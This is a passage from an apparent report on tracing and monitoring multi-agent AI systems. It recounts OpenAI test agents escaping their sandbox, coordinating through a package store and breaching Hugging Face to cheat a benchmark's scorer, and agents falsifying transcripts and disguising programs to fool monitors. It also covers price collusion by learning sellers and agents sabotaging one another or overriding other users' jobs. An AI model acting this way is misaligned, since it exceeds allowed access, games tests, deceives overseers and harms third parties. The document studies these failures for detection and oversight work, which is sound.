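Traccia has seven layers. The first is the AI application, and the second records its activity as spans. The third works out costs and builds the tree of steps, which the fourth displays on dashboards with alerts for excessive spending, retries, running time, tokens or errors. The fifth looks for guardrails, which are safety checks on a model's inputs or outputs. Staff use the sixth to register their AI systems, review flagged traces and log incidents. The seventh exports the results as an evidence package.

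Naik and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps decide on loans:

1. The company registers the assistant as a high-risk system.
2. One guardrail looks for attempts to override the assistant's instructions and blocks them before they reach the model.
3. Another replaces personal details, such as email addresses, with a marker.
4. The model makes a recommendation. Traccia records the model's name, the time taken, the tokens used, and hashes of the input and output.
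5. A member of staff approves or rejects the decision, and Traccia links the review to the trace.
6. The exported package matches the records to articles of the EU's AI Act, such as those on record-keeping and human oversight.

Traccia also has a rule about how spans relate to each other. When a task ends, it checks the trace for model calls and tool use, and reports any expected guardrails that are missing. A check for errors could miss these gaps, because every span may have finished successfully.

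Naik and colleagues don't measure how many failures Traccia detects. They only compare its features with those of eight other platforms, and they are judging their own product. Traccia mostly observes and alerts, and they leave actively blocking agents' operations to future work. By default, it limits spans to ten levels of nesting so that a runaway loop can't exhaust the computer's memory. This is sensible, but a long circle of handoffs could exceed the limit, and the record might then be incomplete in the kind of case the cycle rule is meant to detect.

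### Volume, privacy and trust

Agent teams can produce more data than a company wants to keep. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' illustrative examples, 45 agents write 100,000 log lines a minute, or 144 million a day, and the company keeps 10 percent. The way it chooses them matters a great deal. If the company kept each span with an independent probability of 10 percent, a five-span trace would survive intact with probability

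0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or once in 100,000 tasks. It would do better to make the choice once, at the first span, and pass it along with the identifiers. One task in ten would then have a complete trace, but the other nine would have none. A third method is to hold every span until the task ends, then keep the traces that break a rule and a random sample of the rest. This suits rare failures, but it needs more temporary storage and can recognise only the failures that somebody has already written a rule for.

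Agent traces also contain more private material than ordinary server logs, because the evidence is often in the text of prompts and answers. Traccia can remove personal details before the data leave the application, but it finds them by matching recognisable patterns, such as the format of an email address, so it would usually miss a customer's description of an illness.

Removing details can also make records harder to match. If two agents replace a customer's address with the same generic marker, nobody can use it to link that customer's separate tasks. Replacing each address with a consistent code, calculated with a secret key, would preserve the link without revealing the address. Even then, a central store of records is an attractive target because an intruder could learn from it how the whole team works.

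The records may still be inaccurate. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), a scientific agent calls the tracing tools itself, so the trace has gaps if the agent skips or delays a call. A language model then groups the reports into larger tasks and can add steps that never happened. Software that records calls automatically avoids the gaps, but an agent with enough access to the machine might still be able to alter that software.

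Traccia's hashes help reveal changes made after a record was written, but they can't show that the record was accurate. If the hash is stored beside the record, anyone who can change both can calculate a new hash, so someone else should keep a copy of the original hash.

*AgentSight* (2025) records an agent's actions from outside the agent, without needing its cooperation. It observes the agent from the operating system's kernel, which handles every file access and every new program, and from the network connection to the model. One weakness is that these records show a file being deleted but not which instruction led to it, so the software has to match actions to instructions. It can also miss messages between two agents inside one program, because the kernel may not handle them.

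*ExecWeave* (2026) combines kernel records with other records in a single graph and labels each link with the evidence for it, including whether the software inferred the link. An investigator can then tell a recorded handoff from a guess based on timing. But kernel records cover only the machines a company controls. When an agent acts on another company's systems, the rest of the evidence is in that company's logs.

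## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could see the break-in but not who was behind it. OpenAI had detailed records of its agents' actions but didn't know that they had attacked Hugging Face. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on July 20, a week after it ended.

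### The test and the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

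The agents could all install software from one internal package store. They used it as a message board and found weaknesses in it that let them reach the internet.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's version of the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which (22 percent) no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful files about the test. Between July 11 and 13, they used login credentials they had found exposed online, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, to reach its servers, private code and some private data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to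 be linked to ExploitGym or a similar test.

### Who saw what

The table shows the events from three vantage points. The agents' messages and transcripts (records of their reasoning and actions) existed at the time, but investigators pieced together most of that column afterwards.

| Date | Agents' messages and transcripts | OpenAI's staff | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | First message board, then unauthorised internet access | One team notices both | No known alert |
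| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator access to the package store | Alert about a port sweep; the test continues | No known alert |
| July 4–7 | Heavy activity overloads the store | Outage; staff find the compromise, rebuild the store and resume testing | No known alert |
| July 8–10 | New message board; agents share exposed Hugging Face credentials | No known alert | Automatic checks reject some agents as bots |
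| July 11–13 | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face | No known alert | Staff detect the intrusion and cut off access |
| July 16–17 | No major event reported | Staff ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Company discloses an attack by unknown AI agents |
| July 19 | Agents gain wide access to OpenAI's research systems | Alert about unusual account activity; staff begin stopping the tests | Attacker still unknown |
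| July 20 | Stored files contain Hugging Face credentials | Staff contact Hugging Face about the credentials | Staff have already replaced two of them |

OpenAI's staff noticed part of the problem three times before the attack. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym agents and found that these agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

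The third sign was the outage on July 4. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outage prompted an internal investigation, which showed that agents had compromised the store. Responders took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and told the software's developer about the weakness. They brought a new copy online on July 6, and testing resumed the next day.

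OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at this point and didn't understand the significance of the agents' communication. Yet responders had found the board eight days before they investigated the outage, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI already had the information to connect these events, but it needed someone to receive all three reports and treat them as one problem.

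The new store also removed only part of the problem. It started without the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the test's main model while an earlier message board was in use, and its agents set up another board on July 8. The evidence that the model had learned this habit was in its training records, which security staff monitoring network data would not normally see. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly level while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply, so a simple count of incidents would not have shown the increase.

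Hugging Face detected the attack by combining weak evidence from within the company. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security data to separate real signals from daily noise, and that a correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion. Co-founder Thomas Wolf later described the first signs at a conference in Helsinki. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, staff saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and the pattern soon suggested that this was not an ordinary human attacker.

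Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained attack code, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days and showed which credentials the attacker had touched. On July 16, the company still didn't know which model was behind the attack. It reported the incident to law enforcement and published what it knew.

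OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. This is a clear case of differential observability. Hugging Face had seen the failure, while OpenAI, which was responsible for the agents, believed it had dealt with a problem in its package store.

### The match on July 20

On July 19 at 12:03 UTC, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving accounts and permissions. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests at 17:37. They still had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

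The connection emerged during a routine clean-up, when responders found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports, based on a talk by OpenAI, that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because someone had used them in the attack.

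OpenAI lists three matches between the two investigations:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found.
- Both companies had come across the same account at Organization 1.
- The network name of OpenAI's package store appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

Each match could have had another explanation, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if all three had separate ones, and OpenAI also had records of its own agents collecting the credentials. Two unrelated attackers can hold the same stolen credentials. The password for the account at Organization 1 had leaked publicly, so anyone might have used it. An outside hacker could also have taken over the package store and attacked through it, which would explain why OpenAI's network name appeared.

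The credentials served as a trace identifier because staff could use them to match the two companies' records. But nobody had designed them for this purpose, and OpenAI discovered the match while asking for something else.

Hugging Face had some clues to the attacker's identity. It had found the network name, and its systems had rejected some of the agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name or whether anyone there recognised it. Even if someone had, Hugging Face couldn't have told from its own records whether OpenAI's agents were responsible or a hacker was using OpenAI's machines.

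OpenAI was in a much better position. Any of several hundred transcripts would have shown an agent attacking Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have discovered the attack by reading one, without Hugging Face's logs. On July 19, though, the attacker's identity was what logicians call distributed knowledge, which no member of a group knows alone but the group can work out by pooling what its members know.

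OpenAI announced its role on July 21. Forlini (2026) complained in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that a week later, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI only a short list. OpenAI published its full report on August 26.

### Reconstructing the collective

Hugging Face's report attributed the attack to a single agent, "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models", as quoted in skybrian's summary in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company had recovered about 17,600 actions from the attacker's logs on a code sandbox. The logs showed what the attacker did and that it used many short-lived environments, but not how many agents took part.

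The number came from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes the investigators' six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning. Most of the entries were fragments of files. After reassembling these, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

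The board showed what agents had told one another, but often with too little context to understand it. The transcripts showed what each agent was trying to do and how it reacted to the messages it read. The investigators combined the two records in three main steps.

On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they picked random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated this analysis on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the agents' activity, so for the third visit it supplied every transcript that a simple search could link to the main board during the attack.

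The investigators then repeated the test with 100 random messages. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them, and probably the right agent for six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. That is plausible, but 99 out of 100 is also compatible with a true share slightly below 95 percent.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those times to put events in order. They found entries where an agent had seen the current time and estimated the times in between. For example, if an agent saw 10:00 in one entry and 10:10 twenty entries later, they would place the fifth entry after the first at 10:02:30. They tested this method on about 139,000 known times by hiding each one and estimating it from the others. Half of the estimates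 were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

**Linking messages to agents.** At first, the investigators weren't sure that each name on the board belonged to one agent. They mistook the name of an important coordinator, which began with "PHASEONE", for a stage in one of the agents' projects. Once they had enough transcripts to trace the messages to their writers, they realised their mistake and could also follow chains of instructions. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received tasks from this coordinator, either directly or through other agents.

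The agents themselves could be wrong about the group. The agent that started the main board wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It apparently didn't realise how much its own first message had inspired them.

The transcripts also improved the explanation of the agents' motive. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test, by an agent that expected to find the test's datasets and solutions there. This was right as far as it went. But when Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers, 97 showed an interest in the software that would score their answers and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60 of them and solutions for about 30. (The investigators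 didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.)

Many of the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI used no such check. An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs could hardly have guessed that this mistaken belief led to much of the attack.

Hundreds of agents could also have warned someone, because they could read the board and often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. The teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied also often left problems to others, but many of these agents had another reason to stay silent, because they were trying to cheat.

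The security company HiddenLayer, which had no access to either company's systems, analysed files from the attack using only publicly accessible sources.

### How reliable the records are

Agents experimenting with ways to fool the scorer had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, so that some recorded actions or results differed from the real ones. All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but their search missed some cases known from other evidence, so the true number is probably higher. Many transcripts also lacked short stretches of activity for technical reasons.

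A false entry in an agent's transcript doesn't change the messages the agent sent to other agents or the events that Hugging Face's servers recorded. An investigator who compares the transcript with those records may notice that they disagree.

The message board record may also be unreliable. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, one day after agents gained access that might have let them edit or delete messages. The investigators found only failed attempts to do this in their transcripts, but those transcripts ended before July 19. Agents also communicated elsewhere, although OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages sent through the package store.

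Hugging Face's report that it cut off the attackers on July 13 fits the other records. OpenAI dates the last significant attack to the same day, and the transcripts show agents finding that their credentials no longer worked. But a large share of the agents, including the attack's leading coordinators, had already stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 on July 12. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. Someone with only Hugging Face's logs might have credited its defences with the drop in activity.

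Another limitation is that AI agents did most of the reading. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It made errors that they overlooked for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described a malicious act without making clear that the act was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

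OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators didn't examine the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or whether its safeguards were adequate. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

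### What one good monitor could have caught

Much of the danger was visible in individual actions. An agent that uses someone else's credentials or runs commands on another company's server is doing something wrong, whatever the other agents are doing. A monitor could detect this from that agent's transcript alone.

OpenAI presents evidence that its monitors would have detected the attack. In Codex, a second model can review risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on some of the transcripts from the attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, Codex's instructions and software reduced agents' tendency to compromise outside systems by more than 99 percent.

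These tests are encouraging, but OpenAI ran them on its own systems after it knew what to look for. OpenAI does not report a false-alarm rate, which matters when tens of thousands of agents run at once. Many of the agents' tasks also legitimately involved attacking software, so a monitor would have to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

Even occasional checks might have revealed the attack. Suppose that OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, of which 700 attacked Hugging Face. The chance that 100 randomly chosen transcripts would include at least one attacker is

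1 − (1 − 700/30,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91.

But it would be hard to estimate the size of the attack from the sample. If two of the 100 transcripts showed an attacker, the full set could plausibly contain anywhere from about 70 to 2,100 such transcripts. Each transcript, read alone, could also look like one agent misbehaving, without showing that another agent had assigned the work or that hundreds of others were using the results.

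Investigators needed both the message board and the transcripts to see the scale of the collective. OpenAI had both, so in principle it could have combined them at any time. Somebody had to compare records from two companies to establish that these agents were the attackers Hugging Face was looking for. Neither part of the case fits the definition of a relational failure well, because many of the individual actions were unacceptable in themselves.

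A better monitor would also have helped only if staff had acted on its alerts. On June 27, the security tool worked and the responders found the right test, but the test continued. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also writing rules on when staff must escalate signs of unauthorised coordination between agents, and which teams they must then involve. These rules address the problem of May and June, when different people each knew only part of what was happening.

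A more recent case suggests that the delay between detection and response may persist. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its security. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox during training on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

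The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The larger figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations. If the figure is correct, anyone who relied on OpenAI's public reports would not have known about most of these incidents.

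## Market and shared-resource failures among separate agents

Many individual actions in the attack on Hugging Face were plainly wrong. Agents with different owners can also cause harm even when each does something that looks reasonable, such as setting a price or placing an order.

The main concern in markets is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages or making an agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that US courts now generally require evidence of an express agreement, so tacit collusion by itself isn't illegal.

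### Two sellers who charge 10

Suppose sellers A and B offer the same product, which costs each of them 4 to make. Each round, 100 buyers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller, as long as the price is 10 or less. If the prices are equal, each seller gets 50 buyers. Prices are whole numbers.

When both sellers charge 10, each earns (10 − 4) × 50 = 300. If A undercuts to 9 while B stays at 10, A earns (9 − 4) × 100 = 500, so A forgoes 200 in that round by staying at 10. If both sellers considered only the current round, they would undercut each other until both charged 6 and earned 100. They would stop there because cutting to 5 would bring no extra profit.

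A may have a good reason to stay at 10 if B retaliates against price cuts, as in this history:

| Round | A's price | A's sales | A's profit | B's price | B's sales | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 300 | 10 | 50 | 300 |
| 2 | 9 | 100 | 500 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 6 | 50 | 100 | 6 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 300 | 10 | 50 | 300 |

A earns 600 in rounds 2 to 4, but would have earned 900 by staying at 10.

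A's log of its own prices and sales shows that a price of 9 can bring in an extra 200, and that sales at 9 then fell to zero. The drop could mean that B cut its price or that the buyers left. B's log shows a price cut after a round without sales, which is normal competition. Only the joint price history shows that B's cut followed A's and that both sellers then returned to 10. If this happened repeatedly, it would be good evidence that retaliation sustains the price.

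When prices are public, either seller can easily assemble the joint history by recording both. But if neither seller ever cuts its price, every recorded price is ten. The history then can't show what would happen after a cut, so someone has to cut a price to find out.

### Algorithms that punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran this test on simulated sellers. Each seller used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the long-run profit expected from each price in each situation. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the table after seeing its profit. Each seller had 15 possible prices and a memory of both sellers' last prices, so its table covered 15 × 15 = 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The algorithms started with no information about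 the market and couldn't send messages.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, normally until neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured collusion by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. The average gain was between 70 and 90 percent, depending on how the algorithms learned and experimented.

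High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a badly trained algorithm may have failed to learn that a lower price earns more. The researchers therefore took two algorithms that had settled on high prices and forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other then cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut left the algorithm that made it worse off overall. After a small forced cut, both algorithms set even lower prices in the next round, which is hard to explain as a drift back to the usual price.

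When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory, the algorithms couldn't punish each other, and profits stayed close to the competitive level. Adding sellers weakened the collusion but didn't end it. The profit gain fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

The study's main weakness as a guide to real markets is that its algorithms typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle.

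### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent received its own recent sales and profits, both sellers' recent prices, and notes it had written to itself. The agents couldn't contact each other, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

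The researchers tested two sets of instructions 21 times each. The first repeated that profit was important. The second encouraged riskier experiments and included a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both, but the first set led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. The researchers later found that the results also held with GPT-5.2.

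A seller could therefore cause collusion without intending it, and asking the model might not reveal the risk. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it wouldn't.

The agents' notes offered some evidence of a motive. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences about their plans mentioned a price war, so a search for the phrase would have found it in fewer than 0.3 percent of them. But 221 of the 239 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by an average of about 5 percent of the monopoly markup.

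The prices also fitted a pattern of reward and punishment. When one seller's price was a dollar lower, the other's next price tended to be about 10 cents lower under the profit-focused instructions, compared with about two cents under the other instructions. Measuring this correlation requires both sellers' prices, and it is weaker evidence than a forced price cut.

An accurate account of an agent's reasoning doesn't rule out collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models and found that some described their reasoning accurately while keeping prices above the competitive level.

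Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar game with three to eight agents, all with the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, so any one agent's messages would have revealed the collusion. Without a channel, they used a public list of prices to match one another to the penny. The matching doesn't establish that they feared retaliation. Copies of a model tend to make the same choices, as Anthropic points out, and competing sellers with equal costs may also end up at equal prices.

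### Testing one seller for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang make the strongest case for auditing a single seller. They propose measuring the seller's regret, the profit it gave up by not using better prices. An auditor doesn't need the competitor's records or either seller's code.

Let p_t be the price the seller charged in round t, and u_t(p) the profit it would have made at price p if its competitors' prices had stayed the same. A replacement rule σ swaps each price for another, such as "whenever you charged 10, charge 9 instead". Over T rounds, the regret is

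R = max_σ (1/T) Σ_t [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

If A and B always charge 10, A's regret is 200 per round and A fails the audit. If both always charge 6, no replacement price earns more, so the regret is zero. A fails at 10 even if it stayed there for fear of retaliation, since Hartline and colleagues regard prices sustained by punishment as collusive.

The replacement rule matters because a simpler comparison with the best single price would miss some collusion. In one example, a seller can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its competitor's price. The seller couldn't earn more by charging everyone the same price, but it could by replacing 0.66 with 0.60 and keeping the 0.30 price.

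The audit requires a log of the seller's prices, its sales and the probability with which its algorithm chose each price. It assumes that the seller's cost is constant and lies within a range the auditor knows. The original version also requires the algorithm to try every price occasionally, so that the auditor can estimate how much the seller would have sold at each.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the last requirement, partly because sellers may have harmless reasons to avoid certain prices. For prices without data, it assumes the highest regret consistent with the log. If A had always charged 10, its log would be consistent with sales of up to 100 at a price of 9, so the test would still find a regret of 200. But an honest seller that had always charged 6 would fail too, because its log would also be consistent with the same 50 customers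 paying 10. It would have to try some higher prices to pass.

A seller that passes has shown that its prices were close to the best available, given what its competitors did and some plausible cost. The result covers only the logged period and doesn't certify the algorithm for other markets. If every seller has low regret at its true cost, their prices together approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by changing its price while the others kept theirs. In simple markets, these prices are competitive.

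### Where the regret test fails

The test can miss collusion if the auditor doesn't know the seller's cost. When both sellers charge 10 and A's cost is c, the profit A forgoes by not charging 9 is

(9 − c) × 100 − (10 − c) × 50 = 400 − 50c.

This is 200 at the true cost of 4 but zero at a cost of 8. An auditor who considers any cost up to 8 plausible will therefore pass A. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. Colluding Q-learning sellers failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the range of permitted costs was much too wide. They suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry.

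The test can also fail a seller that isn't colluding. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the test flags algorithms that make statistical mistakes as well as those that have learned to collude. A seller that hasn't learned the advantage of charging 9 will have the same regret as one that avoids that price to prevent retaliation. The auditor can tell them apart only from how the competitor responds to price cuts. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept that some sellers that fail may be innocent, but consider the standard fair because algorithms that can meet it already exist.

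A third weakness is that one seller can pass honestly while buyers still pay high prices. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove that this can happen without any retaliation. In the example, suppose B ignores A and picks its price at random, charging 10 in 70 percent of rounds and 8 in the rest. A's best price is then 9, which earns it

0.7 × 500 = 350

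per round on average, compared with 340 at a price of 8 and 300 at 7. B earns 0.3 × 400 = 120. Both earn more than the 100 they would get at the competitive price of 6, and buyers pay 8.70 on average. A has no regret and passes. B would fail, because against a seller that always charges 9 it could earn 400 by always charging 8. The audit can therefore protect buyers from this strategy only if it covers both sellers.

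Some collusion leaves no trace in a single seller's prices. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, study auctions in which each bidder's own bids look exactly like those of an honest competitor, but the bidders tend to bid low at the same time. Tests on one bidder's history flag colluding bidders no more often than honest ones, however much data they use. Comparing pairs of bidders can detect the collusion, which makes it a relational failure like the two matching coins. However, honest bidders' bids are often correlated too, so the comparison can't reliably detect weak coordination.

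Regret testing is therefore a good way to find suspicious prices from one vantage point, especially when costs are well known, but it is much less useful for explaining those prices.

### Three agents and one codebase

Agents can also interfere with each other when they share a computer system. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents running the same Claude model shared a server, and each was assigned to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

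With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and installed harmful code disguised as another agent's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Of the runs with Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already locked the others out. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions.

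A monitor could have caught the sabotage by reading one agent's transcript, because disabling a colleague's account is unacceptable whatever the reason. Finding the cause would have required comparing the three users' instructions, since each was reasonable on its own but the agents couldn't all succeed. The users of the losing agents would also need the other agents' records to understand fully why their own had given up.

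The sabotage could also deceive monitors. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program report that it was the TypeScript version, so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. If this worked, the script would detect a healthy TypeScript program while users got the Rust one, a case of differential observability.

Anthropic also had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Without a way to coordinate, they flooded it by checking for openings 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. This failure could be detected without comparing agents' logs, because one agent's log would show its own excessive requests and a counter on the queue would show the total.

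### Shared budgets, appointments and orders

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested less hostile conflicts in *Worse Together*, using 77 scenarios and up to five models. Each agent served a different user, and the agents had no common goal, unlike those in the programming teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied. The researchers compared these groups with a single coordinating agent that served every user.

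The table gives results for teams whose agents could message one another. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible value, and the last row shows the percentage of urgent cases handled successfully.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
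| Queue for software changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In groups of four to 16, researchers each had an agent run jobs overnight, but the shared computing budget couldn't cover all the jobs. In one scenario, four users wanted 288 million tokens but shared a budget of 100 million. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of 16.

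An inactive agent's log doesn't show whether its inactivity was a mistake, because an agent with unimportant jobs may be right to leave the budget to others. A counter on the budget would show how much the agents had spent, but not whether they had spent it on the most valuable jobs or on work they never finished. To judge that, someone has to compare all the users' priorities.

Some harm was visible in individual logs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Yet runs with such interference usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario. A monitor that counted these actions would therefore often flag the runs with better group results, although the affected users would have good reason to complain.

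Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped Claude teams of every size. When the leader had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator.

Agents for urgent patients tried to get appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving a routine patient to another time. In half the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 teams missed a patient's deadline in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. A reviewer could have recognised the urgency from that agent's log and checked the calendar for an appointment. The agents often had the information but booked a later day instead of moving a routine patient.

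With Sonnet 5, a single agent had all the facts in only 47 percent of the missed cases, so a reviewer would more often have had to combine several logs. Anthropic had found a similar weakness when it divided facts among groups of four agents so that the facts all four knew favoured the wrong choice. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. However, a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

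More communication didn't necessarily help at the clinic. In the same set of runs, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81 percent of cases when they could use only the shared calendar and patient notes, and in 70 percent when they could also send messages. Clearer instructions helped much more. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 95 percent of cases when the researchers told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish booking before ending the call.

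In the last set of scenarios, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

In 94 to 99 percent of the teams' completed orders and bookings, the agent that finalised the order either belonged to the user who had the request or had been sent a message about the request. But the request was in that agent's working context only 47 to 67 percent of the time, because the agent could finish the order before its software delivered the message. The sender's log would show that it had passed on the request, and the other agent's log would show an order consistent with everything it had read. Comparing the two logs reveals that the message arrived too late, which makes this a relational failure.

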